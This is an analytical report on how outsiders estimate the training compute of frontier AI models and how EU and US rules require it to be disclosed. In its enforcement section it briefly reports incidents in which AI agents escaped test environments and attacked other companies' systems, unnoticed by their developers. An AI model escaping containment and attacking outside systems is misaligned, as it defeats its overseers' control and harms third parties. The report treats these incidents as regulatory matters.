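| MFU | 32 to 36% | Leak |
| Peak speed per chip | 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats | Nvidia's specification |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion | Leak |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion, counting repeats | Leak |

The hardware figures give 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model figures give 2.2 × 10^25. This agreement is weak confirmation because every number except the peak speed comes from the same leak, and whoever compiled the figures could have calculated some of them from the others.

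Relying on the copies is risky because they have mistakes of their own. *GPT-4 Tokens* gives the compute for generating one token as about 560 trillion FLOP, but a model with 280 billion active parameters needs about 560 billion FLOP, a thousand times less. The error doesn't affect the training total.

Epoch AI's methods page uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label covers anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The leaked figures give a much narrower range, but the label's range is wider to account for the possibility that the leak is wrong.

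Others have treated the estimate as fact. The forecasting site Metaculus ran the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) and resolved it in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10^25, a number OpenAI had never published. The forecasters' combined prediction, which was judged against that number, was 1.3 × 10^25.

A statement by Inflection, a rival AI company, offers a weak check on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute. By Epoch's estimate that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection had reported for its earlier, weaker model. If the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch's estimate. But Inflection-2.5 could have been more efficient, and Inflection may have taken its figure for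 GPT-4 from the same leak.

### Grok 4: vague statements and an assumed increase

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No leak gives a full set of inputs for this model. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3's training and assumed how much more xAI had used for Grok 4:

| Input | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Grok 3's hardware and training time | Public remarks by xAI and Elon Musk, and what was known about Colossus |
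| Increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Total of 246 million H100-hours | Calculated from the two inputs above |
| Rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour | Epoch AI's assumption, from market prices |

Epoch AI calls xAI's statements "often vague" and warns that the GPU-hours and FLOP are very uncertain. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI publicly claimed to have used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio doesn't give a total because the claim doesn't include the Grok 3 figure.

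The published totals for Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile. Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 246 million GPU-hours gives about 565 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 57 percent of an H100's BF16 peak. That is well above Llama 3's average of 341 TFLOP/s and above Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50 percent, which would give only 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP for the same GPU-hours. Training in FP8 could explain the high rate, since 565 TFLOP/s is only about 29 percent of the FP8 peak. The two totals may also come from different versions of the estimate.

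Epoch AI may have lowered its estimate of Grok 3's training compute since mid-2025, when it listed 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labeled the figure "high-precision". If that figure still held, Grok 4 would have taken only about 9 percent more compute than Grok 3. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, unless that stage was very small for Grok 3.

Epoch AI's estimates of Grok 4's cost, electricity use, water use and emissions can't be used to check the figure of 246 million GPU-hours, because they are all calculated from it. If that figure is twice the true one, all four estimates are about twice as high as they should be.

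### How the errors multiply

Suppose a developer trains a model on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and discloses nothing else. Outsiders believe it used 50,000 to 100,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at an MFU of 30 to 45 percent. The lowest values together give 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 4.7 × 10^26. These estimates differ by a factor of 6, although each range spans at most a factor of 2, because the uncertainties multiply (2 × 2 × 1.5).

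One more figure from the developer can narrow this considerably:

| What the developer discloses | Lowest total (FLOP) | Highest total (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.78 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 6 |
| MFU of 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 4 |
| 80,000 chips | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 3 |
| 173 million GPU-hours | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 |

GPU-hours are the most useful figure because they replace both the chip count and the duration. They would be much less useful if the chip type were also unknown.

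The sixfold range is pessimistic in that all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If the inputs vary independently and each is uniformly distributed on a log scale, 90 percent of the totals fall between 1.1 and 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of about 2.8. But the inputs often aren't independent. A single bad source can supply all of them, as could have happened with GPT-4, and then the errors don't cancel out.

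The true value can also lie outside a range that seemed safe. For Beam, the usual assumption of 30 to 50 percent MFU would have been far too high. The Information reported on an internal memo that put xAI's MFU at around 11 percent when the company had about 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival told the publication that most competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent. The 11 percent doesn't necessarily apply to a final training run, since researchers often leave GPUs idle between experiments. But applying a good run's MFU to a company's whole stock of chips could greatly overestimate the compute it used.

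Uncertain inputs produce a wide range of estimates for GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). Multiplying the two low values together, and then the two high values, gives a range of 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours. Assuming a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 30 to 50 percent of the H100's peak BF16 throughput, that becomes 9.3 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

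The mid-2025 list, however, gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently estimated from its benchmark scores. This is below the lowest hardware estimate. A mid-range hardware estimate, at 40 percent MFU, is about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, some four times the benchmark figure. An error that large is still within the benchmark method's 90 percent range, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But quoting either number without its uncertainty would badly mislead the reader.

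### What buildings and budgets can show

Outsiders often have better evidence about data centers than about training runs, because large buildings and bills are hard to hide. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity it was using at the end of each year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the latest figure, 1.9 gigawatts, into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, up from roughly 400,000 a year earlier.

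This conversion requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI used and what the gigawatts include. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes they measure the peak power draw of the computing equipment. If OpenAI's figure also included cooling, the chip count would be lower. OpenAI's reported spending provides a second check. The company spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 900,000 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour. That is between the power-based estimates for the start and end of the year, as expected for a growing stock.

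Satellite images can show where a company has built and how much cooling and power equipment it has installed. Epoch AI based its estimate of the size of GPT-4.5's cluster on images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate. Epoch AI's highest figure is still two and a half times its lowest.

A power permit can set an upper limit on how many chips a site can run. An H100 needs up to about 1.4 kilowatts by Epoch AI's method of accounting for servers and cooling, so a site permitted to draw 150 megawatts could run at most about 109,000 of them. The permit can't show whether the company installed that many or used them all to train one model.

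Financial filings give audited or carefully checked figures, but these cover a whole company. Cloud provider CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its chips took about three months after delivery to start earning money. Analysts can use delays like this to exclude chips that are not yet in use. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Assuming a one-quarter delay, about 16 million of these were working at that point. Assuming a two-quarter delay, about 12 million were.

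Spending is harder to turn into compute because analysts calculate cost in different ways. Three different figures for GPT-4 could all be right. Longport reported that its training cost $63 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during training, and estimates that buying the hardware cost $800 million.

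Outsiders can estimate training compute from a developer's remarks about cost, but the result can be very imprecise. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

This facility evidence doesn't show how much compute a single run used. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training reportedly took, the site could do about 70. It could therefore have trained one enormous model or dozens of smaller ones, or it could have mostly served customers. GPT-6 Astra's training run used only about a quarter of Abilene's capacity.

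The owner of a data center may not be its user. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2. An analyst who still assigned Colossus 1 to Grok would have the wrong company. Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but it says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business.

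An estimate based on one site can also be too low. Google trained Gemini across several data centers, and Meta has built networks to join GPUs in separate buildings. In such cases, counting the chips in one building gives at best a lower limit, and only if all of them were used to train that model.

A company's total spending on compute also doesn't show how much went to training. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 20 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, but some of it paid for answering customers' questions and some for research.

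### What counts as one model's training?

Reinforcement learning makes GPU-hours a poorer guide to FLOP. If a developer splits its GPU-hours equally between pretraining at 40 percent MFU and reinforcement learning at 10 percent, reinforcement learning accounts for only a fifth of the FLOP. An outsider who applied 40 percent to all the hours would overstate total FLOP by 60 percent.

Estimates of that lower MFU are rough. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article, but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, they use 15 to 35 percent. That is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the Chinese companies they studied probably had H800s, which have slower links than H100s.

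When a developer builds a model by further training an existing one, the compute for the extra training can be much more uncertain than the total. OpenAI presumably built its o1 and o3 reasoning models this way, from GPT-4o or its smaller version. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute, and that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under those assumptions, the extra training took between 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range of a factor of 150. The total, including GPT-4o's original training, would be uncertain only by a factor of about 6.4, because the original training accounts for most of it.

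Epoch AI includes a base model's pretraining compute in the total for each model built from it and records later fine-tuning separately. This suits estimates for single models, but adding up the totals for a whole family would count the same pretraining repeatedly, so Denain and Wu count it once when they estimate a company's spending.

Outside estimates of the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs, roughly 10 to 23 percent at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, draw on very different evidence. The two Chinese companies disclosed R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million when they listed in Hong Kong. The OpenAI estimate relies on documents that the company showed investors and that journalists later saw, including a projection for the last quarter of 2024.

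OpenAI's documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would fall from 9.6 percent to about 7 percent.

MiniMax's result depends most on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models would lower the share of final runs in the company's total from about 23 percent to about 12 percent. The 12 percent is slightly too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Even allowing for these problems, final runs are unlikely to make up the majority at any of the three companies.

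Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based mostly on GPT-3 and two open models from 2022. The newer figures for final runs' share of R&D compute spending imply that companies spent about 4 to 10 times as much on R&D compute as on final runs. The two measures differ because a company's spending in one period covers many projects, but the 2024 range now looks too low for companies like these.

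### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT generations used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

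This explains how OpenAI could have used less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than it had time for. Rivals were gaining customers, and experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model, so applying the methods to a smaller one was the faster way to a better product.

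I find this a convincing account of OpenAI's incentives, but it is not a measurement. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are also only illustrative, since Epoch AI says in a note to the same article that it expects GPT-4.5 to have cost close to Grok 4's $500 million. OpenAI hasn't published a total for either model.

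The estimate also depends on which compute is included. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training data, someone could reasonably add part of that model's compute to GPT-5's. If the larger model was GPT-4.5 and all of its training compute was included, GPT-5's total would be higher than GPT-4.5's by definition.

Epoch AI bases its view that OpenAI still used more compute overall on projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You saying that the large companies were putting a lot of compute into finding the best training methods. In the same article, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that this work has to come before a long, expensive training run.

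Epoch AI also predicted that the next major model, GPT-6, would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest ever, which supports the prediction, although "largest" could refer to the number of GPUs rather than the total compute. The description doesn't show whether the claim about GPT-5 is correct.

That is as close as OpenAI has come to testing one of these estimates. No developer appears to have since published an exact total for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra or Grok 4. Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method is more rigorous, but the test could only use models whose compute was already known.

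### The missing models of 2026

Almost no closed model from 2026 has a published estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, for example, gives no training compute for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most complete set of figures is for Astra, but the training duration, one of the most important, has no source. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The cost doesn't corroborate the duration, because Infobae calculated the cost from that duration, multiplying the resulting GPU-hours by $2.50 to $3.50.

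If Astra trained for the duration Infobae gives, on 100,000 GPUs at 30 to 50 percent MFU in BF16, it would have used 5.2 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Grok 4. The range is reasonably narrow only because the calculation treats an unsupported duration as known.

These gaps make the recent part of the field's best-known trend much less certain than the earlier part. Epoch AI reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. In its article on the compute that AI companies use, however, it acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025.

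If compute had grown fivefold per year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the largest model in September 2026 would have taken about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra's 100,000 GPUs would need about 14 months for that much compute at 40 percent MFU in BF16. So growth may have slowed, Grok 4 may have been above the trend when xAI released it, or another company may have trained a larger model than Astra without saying so.

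Leaving out the models without estimates would distort the trend. The 2026 models with enough data for a calculation are mostly open-weight, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If these were the only 2026 models included, training compute would appear to fall sharply, even though companies were buying more chips than ever.

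## What does non-disclosure mean for governments and regulators?

A developer that withholds a figure from the public may still have to report it to a government. In the European Union, regulators can demand the training compute, duration and hardware of models whose developers publish none of these. In the United States, a federal duty to report large training runs lasted less than 15 months. California law applies to developers based on training compute, but it doesn't require them to state the figure.

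### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

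The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before pretraining begins, because they reserve compute well in advance. The Commission can therefore learn of a large run months before the public hears of the model.

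In its notification, the developer has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. It can argue that its model is an exception, but planned safeguards don't count as a reason, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

A separate duty covers general-purpose models below the threshold as well. Annex XI of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires technical documentation of the computing resources, training time and energy consumption. Developers can meet this duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Model Documentation Form* specifies how much detail each reader gets. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

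| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each chip type | One of four ranges, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
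| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

Companies building on the model receive the information meant for them without asking. Authorities must request theirs and state the purpose of each request, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Developers that signed the Code keep the documents for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

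The form has no line for the number of chips, but the AI Office can calculate an average. The sample entries give 90 days elapsed, 400,000 days of Nvidia A100 use and 200,000 days of H100 use, which would mean about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. The AI Office can also check whether the reported hardware could have performed the reported compute. At their 16-bit peak speeds, those chips could perform at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The form's sample entry for compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require 86 percent utilization. The sample entries aren't meant to describe a single model, but the AI Office would have reason to question a real filing with these numbers.

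OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so the AI Office should be able to get figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 that neither company has published. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta didn't sign and that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain the form. The Act's own documentation duty still applies to both companies, but without the level of detail agreed in the Code.

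The EU rules leave two larger gaps. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These include Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation at all if they don't charge for the model and it has no systemic risk.

### How the Commission counts compute

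Under the guidelines, developers can estimate compute from either the hardware or the model. An operation in FP8 counts the same as one in BF16. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters. It also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

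When counting training compute, developers can leave out exploratory research, failed experiments, evaluations and the repeated calculations that save memory. They can also leave out the training of a larger model used as a teacher. For Llama 4 Maverick, the count would include about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its own pretraining but exclude the estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train its teacher, Behemoth. A developer can therefore use a model far above the threshold to produce one that stays below it.

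The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment. A notification of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore describe a run of 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure implies more precision than the rule requires. Outsiders' estimates are usually far less accurate.

One of the Commission's examples probably misses that standard. The guidelines estimate that an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100 hours and an assumed 50 percent utilization. By the other method, that much compute would require 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the examples. The real utilization was probably much lower, or the hours included other work, such as running a teacher model. A developer knows its own utilization and wouldn't have to assume it.

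A footnote about attention also seems to be wrong. It says developers can ignore attention if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the passage length. But a standard dense model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, and attention adds 6 × passage length × width × layers to the compute for each token. Attention's share of the compute is therefore:

6 × length × width × layers ÷ (6 × 12 × layers × width²) = length ÷ (12 × width)

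The footnote should compare a twelfth of the passage length with the layer width, not the number of parameters. For passages of 128,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,700, so any model with billions of parameters easily passes the footnote's test. But in a model with a layer width of 16,000, attention over passages of that length adds 67 percent, more than twice the permitted error. The mistake matters little when most of the training uses short passages.

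### What the public gets

The only document about training that the Act requires developers to publish is a summary of the training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which runs to eight pages for the Gemma 4 family, covers the types of data, where Google obtained them, its web crawlers and its filtering of illegal material. It has no entry for chips, compute or training duration. Everything the public knows about Gemma 4's hardware comes from the technical report, which Google published by choice.

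The summary doesn't help much with an estimate either. The biggest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, would pass 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 54 trillion tokens. The form's top range is more than 10 trillion, so it can't show whether the model passed that point. Google also says it used Gemini 3 models to write synthetic data for Gemma 4. The compute for that counts toward the legal total, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

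Signing the Code hasn't made companies more open in public about compute. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on their transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. None of the scored companies that Soares names as signatories earned more than one point for compute.

Companies that adapt a model could also use a published compute figure. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company can apply that test exactly only if it knows the original total, which is not available to it through the form.

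### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of released models. The other, which also covered copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers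 to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and drafted the necessary documents.

By November, attention had moved to incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

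Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

The requests made public so far concern safety, copyright and these incidents. Requests are confidential, so the AI Office may also have asked for compute figures, but there is no public sign that it has used such figures to challenge a developer's account of a model.

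### The United States: a reporting duty that came and went

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to tell the federal government about training runs, including planned ones, of more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, and reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at their BF16 peak but only half as many at their FP8 peak. The 100,000 H100s that xAI first installed at Colossus would have been just below the threshold in BF16 and at almost twice the threshold in FP8.

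The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 making the reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That ended the reporting duty before most of the developers covered here had built clusters large enough to trigger it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but changed its purpose. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that amount of compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a report at release covering, for example, intended uses and restrictions. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not list training compute, chips or duration among the required items.

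New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10^26 operations, together with a compute cost of more than $100 million, to decide which models it covered. Its reporting duties concerned safety plans and incidents. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These state laws rely on each developer to work out whether its model is above the threshold. A company that publishes the required report implicitly reveals that its model used more than 10^26 operations. If a company publishes no report, its model may be below the threshold, or the company may have miscounted.

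### When are outside estimates good enough?

An outside estimate is good enough for applying a compute threshold if the model is far from it. Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and even if that estimate were three times too high, the true figure would still be above both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much harder to classify. The standard estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 3 percent below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it leaves out attention, which would put the total over the threshold if it added 4 percent. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would raise the total further, although DeepSeek could exclude much of the compute used to train its specialist teachers. The estimate also counts some parameters that do little arithmetic, which inflates it. V4-Pro is probably above the threshold, but outsiders can't be sure, and DeepSeek's own estimate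 could fall on the wrong side of the threshold and still be within the permitted 30 percent margin of error.

That 3 percent could determine what DeepSeek has to do. V4-Pro's weights are open, so below the threshold, DeepSeek doesn't have to give regulators any technical documentation if it meets the other conditions for the open-source exemption. Above the threshold, it has to notify the Commission, prepare the full set of documents and assess the model's risks.

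Outside estimates also leave it unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate from test scores is below that threshold, but the low end of its hardware estimate, 86 million H100 hours, would exceed it if utilization was at least 33 percent. A rough figure for H100 hours from OpenAI could settle the question. More than 94 million hours would put the model above the threshold at any utilization of 30 percent or more, and fewer than 56 million would put it below at any utilization up to 50 percent.

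Officials need to know which chips a developer used to judge how well export controls work, and they can't learn this from a compute estimate. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed whether it trained V4-Pro on Nvidia or Huawei chips, though Ríos and colleagues cite reports that it used both. If DeepSeek did most of the pretraining on Huawei chips, American controls have less influence over Chinese developers than supporters of the controls hope. If it did most of the pretraining on restricted Nvidia chips, the problem is enforcement.

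Naming the chip in a report wouldn't show whether the developer had bought it legally. Investigators need sales and shipping records and serial numbers to establish that, and a company that had broken the rules would have little reason to publish an honest account. The EU's AI Office can ask how many days each type of chip was used, but it doesn't enforce American export law and must keep what it learns confidential.

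Forecasters can tolerate larger errors. If the compute of the largest models grows fivefold per year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the projected date of any milestone by about eight months. Random errors also partly cancel out across many models, but this doesn't make up for missing data on recent closed models. Outside estimates are therefore adequate for measuring long-run growth but poor for judging whether growth slowed in the past year, which is often what a government most wants to know.

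*Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used up to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. Grid operators have to plan for the maximum demand at a particular site, but the Act's documentation gives the total energy for training a model. Epoch AI's figure of 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4, for example, would mean an average of about 142 megawatts if training took three months, or 71 if it took six. Permits and grid connection requests are more useful to grid operators than anything in a model report.

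Outside estimates would be least adequate for verifying an agreed slowdown. Suppose governments agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, the Abilene site has the capacity of about 1.02 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the whole site could complete a banned run in under three days. A tenth of it could do so in about a month while the rest served customers, and satellite images would look the same in either case.

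Inspectors couldn't rely on a published total, because a company that was cheating could publish a false one. They would need to know how many chips each site had and compare that with records of what the chips were doing, preferably records the operator couldn't alter. They would also have to track training runs spread across several sites. This requires access to the machines, and voluntary disclosure can only give inspectors a number to check.

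### Is compute a good measure of risk?

In an objection to the transparency index, Google said that FLOP may be an increasingly flawed proxy for capability or risk. The Commission partly agrees, and in its guidelines it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Its example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. That model is well above the 10^23 guideline but too narrow to be a general-purpose model.

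Improvements in training methods cause a more serious problem. Meta claims it can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If similar savings applied to larger models, one trained with 10^24 FLOP could be as capable as an older one trained with 10^25 but fall outside the presumption. The fixed threshold can also include models that are no longer advanced. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year, but a new model as weak as GPT-4 would still exceed 10^25 FLOP if it took as much compute to train as GPT-4 did.

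Developers can estimate compute before training starts, while a regulator that waits for test results learns about a dangerous model only once it exists. The EU also treats the compute threshold as a first filter. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold or add other measures, and it must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

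The objection therefore supports testing models as well as counting their FLOP, but it is a weaker argument for secrecy. To measure how well compute predicts capability, researchers need compute figures for many models, including recent ones, and developers now withhold those figures. Without them, it is harder to show that compute is becoming a worse proxy, if it is.

### Would confidential reporting be enough?

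Confidential reporting addresses much of the commercial concern about disclosure. The AI Office can get more detail about a cluster than almost any developer publishes, and the EU AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. Confidential reports are also more useful for applying a legal threshold than a published, rounded number, because the regulator can question the method and demand the supporting records.

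The EU's reporting rules are only as effective as the regulator's use of them. Developers submit a notification but keep the other documents until someone asks for them. In the agent incidents, the Commission had received the required reports but still learned of some cases from journalists. Training compute is easier to report, because developers plan their runs and can hardly fail to notice one. But if a company understated a total, few people outside the AI Office could challenge it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help expose false filings that no outsider could detect.

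Independent researchers, voters and governments outside the EU can't use reports filed confidentially with the EU. The US has no federal reporting requirement, so American officials would depend on voluntary cooperation, their own intelligence or the same estimates as everyone else. Confidential filing is enough to enforce the EU's threshold, but it doesn't help outsiders make forecasts or check the regulator's work.

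### Rounded and tiered disclosure

Several proposals fall between full publication and secrecy. One, already used in the Code's form, is to give regulators precise figures and other readers coarser ones. Ríos and colleagues propose that developers routinely include in release documents the hardware used to train and run a model. That would help with supply chains and reproducibility, but not with compute thresholds. The transparency index calls for a rounded chip count as well.

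How a developer rounds matters most near a legal threshold. Here is what different rules would reveal about a model that really took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the standard estimate for V4-Pro:

| Rule | What the developer would report | Does it show which side of 10^25 the model is on? |
|---|---|---|
| Two significant figures | 9.7 × 10^24 | Yes, if the estimate is accurate |
| One significant figure | 1 × 10^25 | No, since 1.4 × 10^25 would look the same |
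| Order of magnitude | 10^24 or 10^25, depending on the rounding | No |
| Ranges that end at legal thresholds | 10^23 to 10^25 | Yes, if the estimate is accurate |

National authorities in the EU get only the order of magnitude of training compute, so their version of the form is least informative at the legal threshold. Public ranges with limits at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 would avoid this problem and still reveal little to rivals, since the two middle ranges span factors of 100 and 10. The EU already makes developers publish ranges for training data size, so adding a line for compute would be a small change to an existing form.

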